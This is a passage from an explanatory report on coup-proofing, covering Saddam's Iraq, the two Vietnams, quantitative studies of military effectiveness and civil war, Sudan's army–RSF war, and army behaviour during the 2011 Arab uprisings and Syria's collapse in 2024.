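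Baghdad stayed quiet during the revolt. Many of its four million people worked for the government or depended on it for their living. The regime controlled the food supply, the police stayed at their posts, and loyal troops were visibly ready to act. The coalition's aircraft do not appear to have attacked those troops. In the south, rebels killed security men who had surrendered, along with the families of officials. Quinlivan suggests that this pushed frightened supporters back towards the regime. The Republican Guard, which had done little to stop the coalition, put down the revolt with great brutality.

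Saddam's protection against coups also worked against a rebellion, which it wasn't designed for. The trusted forces he had kept back survived the war in better shape than the regular army, and they were strong enough to beat the poorly organized rebels.

Saddam based his priorities on this experience. A senior Guard officer told the Americans that the armed forces now had to secure the regime first, prepare for regional enemies second, and defend against another American-led attack third. Saddam also created more forces outside the army. The Fedayeen Saddam, formed in 1994 and run by his elder son Uday, was meant to act quickly against any new uprising. The Al-Quds Army, a part-time militia of perhaps 500,000, was meant to hold its own districts. Both took weapons and recruits from the regular army.

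### How the restrictions hampered the defence in 2003

By 2003 all four of the practices Talmadge lists were in poor shape. Saddam limited exercises because he thought any large manoeuvre could turn into a coup. Moving even a small unit in peacetime could require his personal approval. Commanders couldn't coordinate their defences with the units on their flanks, because he saw no reason for generals to talk to one another except to plot. The Special Republican Guard had no contact with the ordinary Guard. The army wasn't allowed maps of Baghdad, although American planners worried it would make a long stand there.

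After American and British air strikes in 1998, Saddam worried about new rebellions and divided the country into four regions under trusted party men, who controlled all the forces there. One of them got a former naval officer as his military adviser. The officer had no experience of directing large ground forces, but he was soon coordinating the defence of the central Euphrates against an invasion.

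Two Republican Guard divisions show how much a commander's freedom depended on Saddam's trust. The commander of the Baghdad Division, which defended the area around Kut, south-east of the capital, could move only small units on his own authority. Staff officers in Baghdad who had never seen the ground sent him exact positions for his units. The commander of the Al-Nida Division, on Baghdad's eastern approaches, planned his own training, moved a brigade to a new base and telephoned other commanders during the war. When the interviewers asked why he had so much more freedom, he replied that he was a Tikriti and the others were not.

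This is close to what McMahon would predict, since Saddam left an officer from his own group freer to act. That freedom made little difference. The Al-Nida Division had nearly all its tanks in working order and some of the best equipment in Iraq, but most of the Republican Guard had left the field before the Americans entered Baghdad.

Bad information did at least as much damage as rigid command. At a conference in December 1995, Hamdani told Saddam that American aircraft could destroy any heavy force Iraq built, and proposed switching to light infantry and guerrilla war. Saddam accused him of thinking like an American. Other speakers who had planned to say similar things then changed their talks. The air force had planned to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996, but instead reported that it would be stronger by then.

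Saddam's son Qusay also hid bad news from him. Saddam had paid for the repair of some military vehicles, and Qusay's representative found seventy of them freshly painted and neatly parked. When the representative asked to see them driven across the yard, none would start. Qusay ordered the staff not to tell Saddam, because he had already told him that the vehicles worked.

Saddam put his son Qusay in charge of both Guards in 2001, though Qusay had spent only a short time at the front in 1984. On 18 December 2002 Qusay presented a new plan for the country's defence to the Guard's commanders. When some questioned it, he told them Saddam had already signed it. Sultan Hashim, the defence minister and one of the most respected soldiers in Iraq, attended the meeting and did not object.

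The invasion began on 20 March 2003. The Iraqis left most of their bridges standing and did not flood the south, because Saddam expected to survive and thought he would need the roads to send troops against a revolt. Commanders reported victories that had not happened. On 30 March, with American tanks about a hundred miles south of Baghdad, Saddam's secretary told the foreign minister that Iraq was winning and should accept only an unconditional American withdrawal. On 2 and 3 April, Hamdani still had to ask permission to move a brigade.

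The militias did little to make up for this. An adviser who inspected one Al-Quds force found fewer than a tenth of the 30,000 men local officials claimed, and most of the rest of the force went home as the Americans approached. The Fedayeen fought much harder, attacking armoured columns with light weapons, and thousands of them died. Rules issued in 1998 had threatened Fedayeen commanders with execution if their units were defeated.

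Many senior Iraqi officers blamed coup-proofing for most of what happened to the army, but they probably overstated its effect. Sanctions had kept Iraq from replacing the equipment it lost in 1991, its air force was almost useless, and Saddam had convinced himself that France and Russia would prevent an invasion and that the Americans couldn't bear casualties. Hamdani's alternative was to fight in the cities, where American technology would have counted for less. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis thinks this would have caused many more coalition casualties but not changed the outcome. Coup-proofing made the defeat quicker and reduced the invaders' losses, but Iraq was going to lose anyway.

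American troops took control of central Baghdad on 9 April. Saddam hid for eight months before American soldiers found him near Tikrit. An Iraqi court later sentenced him to death for the killings at Dujail, and he was hanged in December 2006. It took a foreign invasion to remove him, and his generals had not turned on him even when American tanks were at Baghdad's airport.

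## How much fighting power does coup-proofing cost?

Researchers can't use Iraq's defeats in 1991 and 2003 to measure how much coup-proofing weakens an army, because Iraq's enemies were so much stronger. Instead, researchers have to compare armies in similar circumstances or look for patterns across many wars. The evidence suggests that coup-proofed armies lose more men and more wars than other armies. But the size of the effect depends on which controls a ruler uses, which units he applies them to and whom those units fight.

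### How each control weakens an army

Talmadge examines these controls in the army of South Vietnam, the American-backed state that fought the communist North until 1975. Its presidents had reason to fear their officers. In 1954 the chief of the general staff boasted that he only had to pick up the telephone to start a coup, and Ngo Dinh Diem needed American pressure to get him out of the country. Diem survived a revolt in 1960 and an air attack on his palace by two pilots in 1962, but officers overthrew and killed him in November 1963. Nguyen Van Thieu, who led the country for most of the rest of the war, had taken part in coup plots himself.

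South Vietnam's presidents Ngo Dinh Diem and Nguyen Van Thieu both preferred loyal officers and held back able ones. In 1957, under Diem, the head of the American advisory mission reported that the army was moving officers who did their jobs well to other duties. General Tran Van Don later said that Thieu kept good men out of senior posts for fear of a coup. Choosing officers this way affects small units first. When a company comes under fire, its captain has to work out where the fire is coming from and move his men before the enemy adjusts. A captain who got his post through connections may do neither. Officers also notice when colleagues who win battles are held back, and ambitious ones may learn to avoid risks.

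Training was scarce too. In the first half of 1969, 66 percent of South Vietnam's manoeuvre battalions, the units that do most of the fighting, did no training at all, and only 4 percent trained for a month or more, even though the country had the facilities and the Americans made training a priority. In an attack, one group usually has to keep the defenders' heads down while another moves, and the artillery has to stop firing at the right minute. Soldiers who have never practised this together tend to get it wrong, so they attack without support and lose more men, or they don't attack. Fear of coups probably doesn't explain all of the neglect, because many commanders had no interest in training and found excuses to avoid it.

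President Diem of South Vietnam sent orders straight from the palace to his corps and division commanders, bypassing the defence department and the general staff, so that large units couldn't combine against him. He and a later president, Thieu, also kept the paratroops, marines and rangers under separate chains of command, which made it hard for them to work together. A commander who must ask the capital before moving a battalion may get his answer after the enemy has moved. South Vietnamese commanders also received conflicting orders from several military and civilian authorities. Both presidents reassigned commanders too often for them to win their troops' full support. Officers became passive, and remained so after Diem was gone.

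Diem's brother ran a secret party, the Can Lao, with so many informers on senior commanders' staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own officers. Thieu later forbade even informal contact between officers. Such an army can't learn much from its battles. A battalion that discovers how the enemy lays ambushes has no easy way to tell the next battalion, and a unit on one side of a valley may not know that the unit on the other side has retreated.

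Each control also makes the others more harmful. A ruler who makes the decisions himself needs accurate reports, but the men reporting to him owe their posts to his good opinion. The rival forces he builds take money from the regular army (Powell 2014, *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*).

Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, reviews this research and gives Libya as another example. (Sudduth also wrote the study of purges described earlier, which was published under the name Koga.) Muammar Gaddafi promoted officers for their ethnic and religious ties, rotated them often and restricted joint training. His army then fought poorly against Chad, a much poorer country with far fewer weapons.

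### North Vietnam and the South's 1st Division

North Vietnam makes a good comparison with the South because both states came out of French rule as poor, mostly rural dictatorships, and both governments interfered constantly in their armies. But they organized those armies very differently.

| | Most of the South Vietnamese army | The North Vietnamese army |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | For political loyalty, with able officers often moved aside | Party membership helped, but officers also needed proven military skill |
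| Training | Rare and half-hearted | Realistic practice in small and large units, with military subjects usually ahead of politics when time was short |
| Command | From the palace, through overlapping chains | By officers in the field |
| Information | Informers on staffs, and limits on contact between officers | Units cooperated directly and met to criticize their own performance |

Political control did not ruin the northern army. Even its small units had political officers, but as the war grew these officers stayed out of combat decisions. They had less power than the early Soviet commissars.

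Talmadge explains the difference by what each government feared most. A coup can remove a ruler overnight, while protests, rebellions and most invasions leave him some time to respond. A ruler who faces several dangers will therefore usually guard against a coup first. She expects the fear of a coup to be greatest where one man or a group of officers rules without strong institutions, and where rulers and officers have clashed before. South Vietnam met both conditions. In the North, many senior party leaders were also senior commanders, and nobody had attempted a coup. Hanoi had a large security police force, but it mainly watched for popular revolt, foreign influence and moderates within the party.

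One southern unit, the 1st Division, adopted some of the North's practices. It held the area next to the border with the North, too far from Saigon to do much to help or stop a coup. Between 1964 and 1966, several commanders there had sided with Buddhist and student protesters. The government sent paratroopers under Colonel Ngo Quang Truong to put the protests down, and Thieu then promoted him and gave him the division. Truong chose his battalion commanders for their skill and held regular, realistic exercises. Northern troops had been moving into the area in large numbers, so the government now had more to fear there from the enemy than from its own officers.

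The division's soldiers came from the same society as the rest of the southern army, so stronger nationalism in the North can't fully explain why the two armies differed. The case is weaker evidence that location and threat made the government loosen its controls. Truong was an unusually able commander who had little interest in politics and had just proved his loyalty, so Thieu may have trusted him wherever he was stationed.

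Talmadge's comparison is mainly about why North and South Vietnam chose different practices. It makes the link between those practices and poor fighting plausible but doesn't measure it. South Vietnam's defeat in 1975 also had other causes, including the withdrawal of American troops and cuts in American aid.

### Losses in battle

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, looked for the cost in battles between states. They expected coup-proofing to damage soldiers' leadership, their initiative and their ability to coordinate different units. Their measure of performance was the number of attackers killed for each defender killed:

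loss ratio = attackers killed ÷ defenders killed

Pilster and Böhmelt found that an attacking army lost more soldiers for each enemy it killed when the attacker had coup-proofed more than the defender. They used the ratio of attacker deaths to defender deaths, so an attack that killed 600 attackers and 300 defenders would have a ratio of 2.

This result comes from comparing the two sides in a war, so it doesn't imply that a coup-proofed army fights badly against every opponent. Iraq and Iran both had parallel militaries during their war, which may be one reason neither could beat the other for so long. The ratio also doesn't show who won, since an army can lose men at a bad rate and still win if it has many more of them. Some of the casualty figures come from governments with good reason to lie about them.

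Measuring coup-proofing is a bigger problem. Statistical studies usually look at how a country divides its soldiers among rival forces, using figures from *The Military Balance*, a yearbook of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Sudduth notes that some scholars find these figures inaccurate and inconsistent. The figures also don't cover whether an army promotes on merit, holds exercises or lets commanders talk to one another, even though the argument about leadership and coordination depends on these practices. Rulers who divide their forces often restrict them in other ways too, so the division may be a rough sign of coup-proofing as a whole. But researchers can't use it to tell which measures weaken an army.

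### Which armies lose wars

Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, collected data on some of the coup-proofing practices themselves. Earlier researchers had often used recent coups as a sign of bad relations between a government and its army, a measure that puts the United States and Iraq in the same category in their 1991 war.

Narang and Talmadge instead answered thirteen questions about each country that fought an interstate war over roughly the past century. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* lists several, including whether an intelligence service watched the regular army, whether the army had repressed dissent in the previous five years, and whether civilian leaders and officers had a regular forum for exchanging information.

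Narang and Talmadge found that countries that coup-proofed, and countries whose armies had a large role at home, were substantially less likely to win their wars, even after accounting for regime type and material strength. Armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit, such as ethnicity or ideology, were about three times as likely to lose as armies that didn't. Armies that took a significant part in running the country lost at nearly three times the rate of the others, perhaps because officers who govern provinces have less time to prepare for war.

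A threefold difference is very large, and it is possible only if the armies that didn't exclude officers lost no more than a third of their wars. If they lost 25 percent, for example, the armies that excluded officers lost 75 percent. Exclusion probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a government that shuts a group out of its officer corps often has other problems that are hard to measure. Wars between states are also rare, so a few cases can change the estimate a lot.

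Neither ideological training nor the presence of paramilitary forces had a significant effect on who won. The first result fits North Vietnam, whose soldiers received a lot of ideological training. The second seems to conflict with Pilster and Böhmelt's result, but they compared battle losses, and a ruler's precautions may cause an army to lose more men without losing the war. Their measure also reflects how much one side coup-proofed relative to the other, while a yes-or-no measure of paramilitary forces counts a lightly armed gendarmerie the same as Iraq's Republican Guard. Still, the results suggest that a ruler gives up less fighting power by creating a guard than by removing good officers.

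Rulers also choose some of their wars, which makes defeats harder to interpret. Powell tested whether rulers who fear a coup start conflicts abroad to divert their armies. In data from 1962 to 2000, the link between coup risk and starting conflicts weakened as rulers counterbalanced more. He argues that coup-proofed rulers have less need to divert their armies, and that those armies are less able to fight. Their records look better than they should if their rulers avoid wars they would probably lose, and worse if stronger enemies force most of their wars on them.

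### Far from the capital

Averages across whole countries can also hide differences within one army. Troops tend to fight worse the farther they are from the capital, partly because supplies and reinforcements arrive more slowly. *Capital gains* (2026), a study in *Conflict Management and Peace Science*, argues that the effect of distance on government troops changes as a ruler counterbalances more. If so, coup-proofing affects some units' fighting strength more than others'.

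Counterbalancing could make an army's fighting power fall faster with distance from the capital, or more slowly. A ruler who keeps his best-equipped and most trusted troops around the palace, as Saddam Hussein usually did, leaves worse ones at the border. But he also watches the commanders near the capital most closely, while units at the border can train and move more freely because they are too far away to seize the palace. The 1st Division fits this second pattern. If that freedom matters more than equipment, coup-proofing should do the most harm close to the capital, which foreign invaders usually reach last.

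### Can a ruler keep control without weakening his army?

McMahon argues that a ruler can guard against coups and keep an effective army by choosing officers with ties to him and then trusting them with more power. This can be consistent with the finding that armies which exclude officers lose more wars, because excluding a group and favouring a few trusted men are different policies. A ruler could put loyal relatives in command of the divisions nearest the palace and promote everyone else on merit. In practice, though, favouring one group usually means excluding others. And in McMahon's main case, Iraq's army in the 1980s, the Republican Guard performed best once Saddam was recruiting for skill, so political ties can't fully explain its performance.

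A ruler who faces a dangerous enemy may also be able to loosen his controls on the army, because McMahon and Slantchev's model implies that a serious threat makes officers more loyal. If he knows how serious the threat is, he can always find a mix of rewards and limits that keeps the army loyal, although the limits sometimes weaken it. He risks a coup when his generals know more about the enemy than he does. If he overestimates the threat, he may give them enough power to overthrow him when the real danger is too small to keep them loyal. Punishing people for bringing bad news probably makes this problem worse.

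Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged wars between states. They argue that long wars close off many of the ways officers plot and carry out coups. A ruler in such a war can therefore loosen his controls at less risk than in peacetime, and some have done so. Talmadge gives the Soviet Union between 1937 and 1941 as an example of an army organized to prevent coups. After Germany became the greater danger, Joseph Stalin adopted more of the practices suited to conventional war. The army improved, though Allied supplies also helped.

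A ruler at war still has to survive the first months with the army he already has. Stalin had a vast country to retreat across and millions of men to replace those he lost. Most rulers have neither, and a short war can end before they change anything. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, raises another problem with the idea that a strong threat makes rulers choose competent armies. If the threat is a popular uprising, a competent army may decline to stop it.

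Some rulers may also not mind a weak army very much. Sudduth cites research by the political scientist Jessica Weeks, who argues that a ruler whose officers can't punish him has less to fear from losing a war. If she is right, the controls that make defeat more likely also help the ruler stay in power afterward.

### Weapons and allies instead of a better army

A ruler who won't loosen his controls can look for strength elsewhere. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, call this strategic substitution. They argue that coup-proofing reduces the return on military spending, because badly led and badly coordinated troops get less out of each new tank. Other kinds of protection then become a better bargain. Suppose that a sum of money spent on an armoured brigade buys 10 units of security in a well-run army and 5 in a coup-proofed one, and that the same sum spent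 on chemical weapons buys 7. The ruler of the well-run army buys tanks, and the ruler of the coup-proofed one buys gas. (The numbers are invented.)

Brown and colleagues found, in worldwide data from 1970 to 2001, that rulers who had coup-proofed sought substitutes for lost fighting power when they faced external threats. The substitutes studied were alliances and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These suit a ruler who distrusts his officers, because he can give a few trusted men control of a chemical or nuclear arsenal, and an ally's divisions don't depend on how well his own generals work together.

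This is reasonable evidence of what rulers try to do, but weaker evidence of why. Few states have pursued nuclear weapons, so that part of the test rests on few cases. A ruler with dangerous neighbours and restless officers might want both a bomb and a presidential guard, even if neither led to the other. The test also doesn't show that substitutes make up for the lost fighting power. Gas helped Iraq against Iran, but Iraq's chemical weapons didn't stop the American-led coalition from driving it out of Kuwait. Such weapons may discourage an invasion but be of little use once a conventional war has started.

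Brown and colleagues expect a ruler with a weakened army to look for an ally, but an ally can also let a ruler keep his army weak. Talmadge thinks this happened in South Vietnam. American troops reduced the danger from the North that might otherwise have pushed Saigon to change how it ran its army. When southern units fought badly, the United States tended to send more help.

American efforts to fix the South Vietnamese army directly also met suspicion. The United States had tacitly supported the coup against Diem, so his successors distrusted officers who were close to the Americans, even though these were often the most competent. American advisers were puzzled that Saigon kept failing to promote the men they recommended. Diem's successors had some reason to worry, since foreign training can help plotters as well as armies. War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* argues that American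 courses give foreign officers prestige and contacts that make them better able to carry out a coup.

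## Does coup-proofing make civil war or the army's defection more likely?

Coup-proofing can lead to civil war in three ways. The ruler's rival armed forces may keep fighting each other after a coup attempt fails, a neglected army may let a rebellion grow, and groups the ruler has thrown out of the government may take up arms. Coup-proofing also affects whether soldiers will shoot at protesters, which helped determine whether several Arab rulers stayed in power in 2011.

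### When a coup attempt becomes a war

Most coup attempts are over within a day or two, partly because officers outside the plot tend to join whichever side looks like winning. A force with its own commander, barracks and weapons can hold out for longer. If it is strong enough to resist the plotters but too weak to defeat them, the fighting may continue. De Bruin (2016), in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, reports that about a quarter of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup. She argues that this is most likely where several independent forces operate near the centres of power. Those forces also need to be there to stop a coup.

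De Bruin's later book compares two coups in the Dominican Republic. In 1963 officers removed President Juan Bosch without bloodshed. In April 1965 soldiers who wanted Bosch back arrested President Reid Cabral, but General Elías Wessin y Wessin, who commanded a separate force with tanks outside the capital, attacked them. A civil war followed, and the United States landed troops within days. According to The Strategy Bridge's summary of the book's wider findings, coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but an armed counterweight makes that outcome more likely.

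Guards resist a coup because they can't trust the plotters' promises. This commitment problem also makes the fighting hard to stop, since the plotters can't trust the guards to accept a new government.

In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) studied deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that attempts against rulers who counterbalanced were no more violent than others. This is compatible with her finding about civil war, because a counterweight may make a rare disaster more likely without changing the death toll of a typical attempt, which lasts a few hours. But the finding about civil war is less certain, because rare disasters give researchers few cases to study.

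### Why rebellions grow

A ruler may accept a higher risk of rebellion because rebels are much less likely than officers to remove him. In a worldwide dataset of leaders who lost power by irregular means, coups removed over five times as many as rebellions did.

Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, tested whether rulers who guard against coups face more rebellion. Using data on 49 African states from 1970 to 2000, he recorded whether a new conflict between the government and an armed group began each year, counting only conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths. He measured coup-proofing by the effective number of ground forces, and controlled for income, population, mountainous terrain, ethnic divisions and coup attempts in the same year.

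| Effective number of ground forces | Chance that a conflict begins in a given year | Chance over ten years, if the yearly chance stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 28% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 46% |

Few countries divide their forces as much as those in the bottom rows. The median in Powell's later worldwide data was 1.6, so the difference between the first two rows is a better guide to the risk most rulers face.

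Powell thinks coup-proofing is linked to civil war partly because it weakens an army against rebels as well as against foreign states. During the wars in Zaire's Shaba province, for example, the air force accidentally bombed the country's own soldiers. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone relied on his paramilitary police and even disarmed the regular army. He held power for seventeen years and retired peacefully in 1985, but civil war broke out under his successor in 1991.

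Poor armies can't be the whole explanation, because many of these rulers also had good troops. Zaire's dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, had a presidential division better trained and equipped than the army, but he refused to send it to fight in Shaba or in the war that overthrew him in 1997. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, argues that this reluctance explains why dictators often stay in power for decades while rebels control parts of their countries. A small rebellion far away is less dangerous to the ruler than an unguarded palace, so he keeps his best units at home, which lets the rebellion grow.

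If he is right, dividing the armed forces should lead to rebellion mainly where the ruler has reason to fear a coup. Powell tested this on 107 authoritarian countries between 1971 and 2011. He estimated each country's yearly chance of a coup attempt from its wealth, economic growth, political system, army size, military spending and time since the last coup. He also left out conflicts that were really coups, which the earlier study had only controlled for. In his simplest model, the effect of one more effective force is

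d = −0.30 + 0.78 × R

With no coup risk, an extra armed force makes no statistically significant difference to the odds of a new conflict. If the yearly chance of a coup attempt is 10 percent, an extra force multiplies those odds by about 1.6, and at 20 percent it multiplies them by about 3.5. For a country with three effective forces, the predicted yearly chance of a new conflict is 1.5 percent with no coup risk, 2.7 percent when the chance of a coup attempt is 10 percent, and 5.8 percent when it is 20 percent.

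This supports Powell's argument but doesn't prove it. His data record how many forces a ruler had, not where he sent them, so Powell inferred the reluctance. He also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. The same figures imply that in countries with a single army, a higher coup risk goes with fewer new conflicts, which his theory doesn't explain.

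Powell's main illustration is Iraq in 2014. The prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, had taken direct control of the special operations forces and enlarged them from about 4,500 men to 10,000. In June, as many as 30,000 regular soldiers fled from about 800 fighters of the Islamic State, a jihadist group. In August, amid rumours of a coup, Maliki spread his elite troops around Baghdad. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, had committed the Republican Guard against Iran in 1986, when losing the war might have cost him his position. Powell's statistics don't cover Maliki's case, because they include only authoritarian regimes up to 2011 and he was an elected prime minister.

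A neglected rebellion can also bring back the danger of a coup, as it did in Mali. President Amadou Toumani Touré had an army of 7,300 men and 4,800 paramilitaries, including a presidential guard called the Red Berets. Mali went two decades without a coup, which Powell regards as a success for coup-proofing. But the army was losing to rebels in the north, and soldiers accused Touré of letting the war continue because it kept him in power. In March 2012 a mutiny over the war turned into a coup, and the Red Berets failed to reverse it. Islamist rebels then took control of nearly half the country. Sudduth and a co-author found that, worldwide between 1950 and 2011, coup attempts were more likely during civil wars but less likely to succeed.

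### Groups shut out of power

In his 2011 article *The Enemy Within*, the political scientist Philip Roessler argues that African rulers have often reduced the risk of a coup by removing rivals, and members of those rivals' ethnic groups, from high office. The ousted officers and ministers can no longer use the state's troops against the ruler, but they can still start a rebellion.

People who have recently held power make dangerous rebels. They know how to organize, and they can trade their knowledge of how the government works to neighbouring states for money and weapons. Ordinary members of their group may join them for protection if the army starts attacking their villages. The government has also lost the local leaders who brought it information and settled disputes on its behalf. If the group lives mostly in one region, the rebels have somewhere to train and hide.

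Roessler found that in sub-Saharan Africa, excluding an ethnic group from power made it less able to carry out a successful coup but significantly more likely to rebel. Coup-proofing by exclusion could therefore provoke a rebellion even if the army remained strong. But rulers probably exclude groups they already consider hostile, and some of those groups might have rebelled anyway.

Purging individual officers may have a different effect from excluding a whole ethnic group. Sudduth and Jessica Braithwaite studied countries that had already been through a civil war and found that when dictators purged senior officers, another war became less likely. They argue that a ruler who can remove powerful men shows possible rebels how strong he is. A purged officer may also find it hard to recruit followers if his ethnic group still has ministers and generals.

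### Sudan's two armies

Sudan's rulers had been dividing their forces for decades. Jaafar Nimeiri, who took power in a 1969 coup, set up competing security organizations to protect himself from another coup. From the 1980s, governments also used militias, often recruited from particular ethnic groups, to fight rebels in the provinces. President Omar al-Bashir eventually made one of these militias his guard (Kurtz 2024, *Power Relations in Sudan after the Fall of Bashir*).

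In 2003 rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, attacked the government. The founder of one rebel group, Khalil Ibrahim, had held posts under Bashir, so the war partly fits Roessler's argument. Bashir fought the rebels with Arab militias known as the Janjaweed, which carried out mass killings of other ethnic groups. In 2013 he formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) from these militias and put them under the intelligence service. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, usually called Hemedti, led the force. The RSF defeated rebels in Darfur, then earned money from gold and fighting in Yemen for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A 2017 law put the force under Bashir himself, and it became in effect his personal guard.

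Bashir avoided the problem Powell describes because he was willing to send the RSF, a force he trusted, to fight rebels far from the capital. But the fighting gave the RSF experience, recruits and an income that didn't depend on him.

When protests over the price of bread spread in December 2018, they were harder to crush because the security forces were rivals. Some soldiers sided with the crowds, and if one force had massacred protesters, another might have taken the protesters' side. In April 2019 the army, the intelligence service and the RSF removed Bashir together. Kurtz argues that they did this to avoid fighting one another and losing their privileges.

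The army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and Hemedti then shared power with civilians until October 2021, when they seized it for themselves. Under pressure from protests, they agreed in December 2022 to hand power to a civilian government, but did not settle how to reform the security forces. GIGA, a German research institute, sees the plan to merge the RSF into the army as the core of their dispute. Hemedti would have lost his independence in a merger, and without one Burhan would have faced a second army indefinitely.

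Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. Matthews, in *Sudan's Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?*, describes it as a failed coup attempt by the RSF. The RSF took the state broadcaster, closed the airport, blocked roads and bridges, and attacked the presidential palace, but didn't capture Burhan, who could still direct the army. Kurtz instead blames a spiral of escalation between the two forces. Each side accused the other of attacking first. Sudan is a clear example of a failed coup becoming a civil war only if Matthews is right, because in Kurtz's account neither force had planned a coup.

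The RSF's size explains why neither side won quickly. Matthews estimates that it has around 100,000 men, with bases across the country, whereas most counterweights are lightly armed and train only to stop coups or keep order. Kurtz considers the two sides almost equally strong. Böhmelt and Pilster expected two equal forces to deter coups best, but in Sudan this balance made the fighting long and destructive.

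The RSF overran most of Khartoum in 2023, and the army recaptured the city in 2025. That October the RSF took el-Fasher, the army's last major base in Darfur. In June 2026 the RSF was attacking el-Obeid, the main city of North Kordofan, but an army offensive that began in July broke the siege. By late November the army had recovered more than 97 percent of North Kordofan and was besieging En Nahud, an important RSF base farther west, according to ABC Color's *Kordofán, la llave con la que el Ejército sudanés cerca Darfur* (2026).

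Many RSF commanders have defected to the army. Al-Ghwell's *En Nahud and the beginning of the end of Sudan's war* compares the RSF to a franchise, in which local commanders control their own men and vehicles and take them when they leave. The war is far from over, since the RSF still holds most of Darfur. The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold* (2026) reports at least 59,000 dead and around 14 million displaced. Other estimates of the dead reach 200,000.

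### Why some armies shot at protesters in 2011

In 2011 crowds in six Arab countries demanded that their rulers step down. Troops in Syria and Bahrain killed protesters to save their regimes, while the armies of Egypt and Tunisia held back. In Libya and Yemen some units changed sides and others stayed loyal.

In 2012, the political scientist Eva Bellin emphasized what officers stood to lose. Officers who owe their posts to family, sect or corruption expect to fall with the ruler, while an army that runs by its own rules can hope to serve the next government. She also argued that shooting at a large, peaceful crowd can split any army's ranks and ruin its reputation. Bou Nassif, in *Endgames*, traces the officers' interests to how each ruler protected himself from a coup.

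| Country | Main protection against a coup | What the army did in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | A small, poor army and a strong interior ministry | Stood aside |
| Egypt | Privileges for generals and a large police force | Stood aside, then took power |
| Syria | Ethnic stacking, elite units under relatives and rival security services | Trusted units shot, while many other soldiers deserted |

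Tunisia's president, Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, had given money and influence to the police and kept the army weak. This made a coup difficult, but it also left officers with little to lose if he fell. He fled on 14 January.

Egypt's generals had much more to lose, because Hosni Mubarak had let them profit from army businesses and comfortable posts after retirement. But little of this money reached the captains and majors who would have had to lead any shooting of protesters. Bou Nassif argues that paying only the top ranks divides the generals from their juniors, and that using the police as a counterweight to the army unites officers in resentment of the police. On 28 January protesters overwhelmed the police, and Mubarak sent in the army. Three days later the army announced that it would not use force, and on 11 February its generals took power.

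Hafez al-Asad filled Syria's key commands with Alawites, and his son Bashar kept this system. Most of the protesters came from the Sunni majority. Alawite officers of every rank could see a threat to their own families, so generals and captains were less divided. Bou Nassif therefore argues that ethnic stacking can protect a ruler against both plots and popular unrest, whereas Greitens thinks a ruler can't design his forces to handle both.

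Bahrain fits his argument, since its Sunni monarchy largely keeps the Shiite majority out of the army. Libya is harder to explain, because much of the regular army deserted Gaddafi even though he had also promoted officers for their ties to him. He had neglected that army in favour of other forces, so officers seem to need a stake in the regime as well as a shared background. The comparison covers only six countries, which differ in several ways, so nobody can say how much each method contributed.

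### Syria from 2011 to 2024

Bashar al-Asad relied on the units he trusted most, including the Republican Guard and the 4th Armoured Division, in which his brother Maher held a command. He used units with many Sunni conscripts more cautiously. Even so, tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, and in July 2011 some of them announced the formation of the Free Syrian Army. Most deserters left alone or in small groups. Few large units changed sides with their tanks, and no group of generals removed Asad.

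Asad's protection against a coup therefore held, but it left him short of soldiers because there were too few Alawites to fill a large field army. In July 2015 he admitted publicly that the army lacked men and had to give up some areas to hold others. By then Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah were helping him, and Russia began air strikes in September. With their support he recovered Aleppo in 2016 and most of the country's large cities by 2020. That year Bou Nassif cited him as an example of a ruler who could lead his country into civil war and stay in office.

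No coup had succeeded in Syria since Asad's father took power in one in 1970, but the army did not hold when rebels attacked in 2024. On 27 November Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that controlled much of Idlib in the north-west, led an attack towards Aleppo, which fell within days. On 4 December Asad ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers, whose wages inflation had made almost worthless. Hama fell the next day. Soldiers abandoned their posts, and many changed into civilian clothes. The rebels entered Damascus on 8 December, and Asad fled to Russia.

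Coup-proofing explains the weakness of Asad's army better than the timing of his fall. The same system had survived much heavier fighting ten years earlier, when his allies could rescue him. By 2024 Russia was occupied in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. The economy had also collapsed, so conscripts had little reason to risk their lives.

Alawite officers had as much to fear as in 2011, but shared fear no longer made them fight either. The danger to Alawites proved real in March 2025, when fighters on the new government's side killed hundreds of Alawite civilians along the coast after loyalists of the old regime attacked government forces. But officers who expect the army to collapse gain little by being the last to resist.

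## Can foreign troops and mercenaries protect a ruler from a coup?

Iranian, Lebanese and Russian forces kept Bashar al-Asad in power for years, mainly by fighting rebels, but other rulers have used foreign troops and mercenaries to protect them from their own officers. These forces have stopped several coups, and in Gabon they restored a president whom plotters had already captured. At other times they have stayed in their barracks while the local army overthrew the president a few kilometres away. Whether they fight depends on their own government or employer, and the ruler can't be sure they will until he needs them.

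### Guards with no faction of their own

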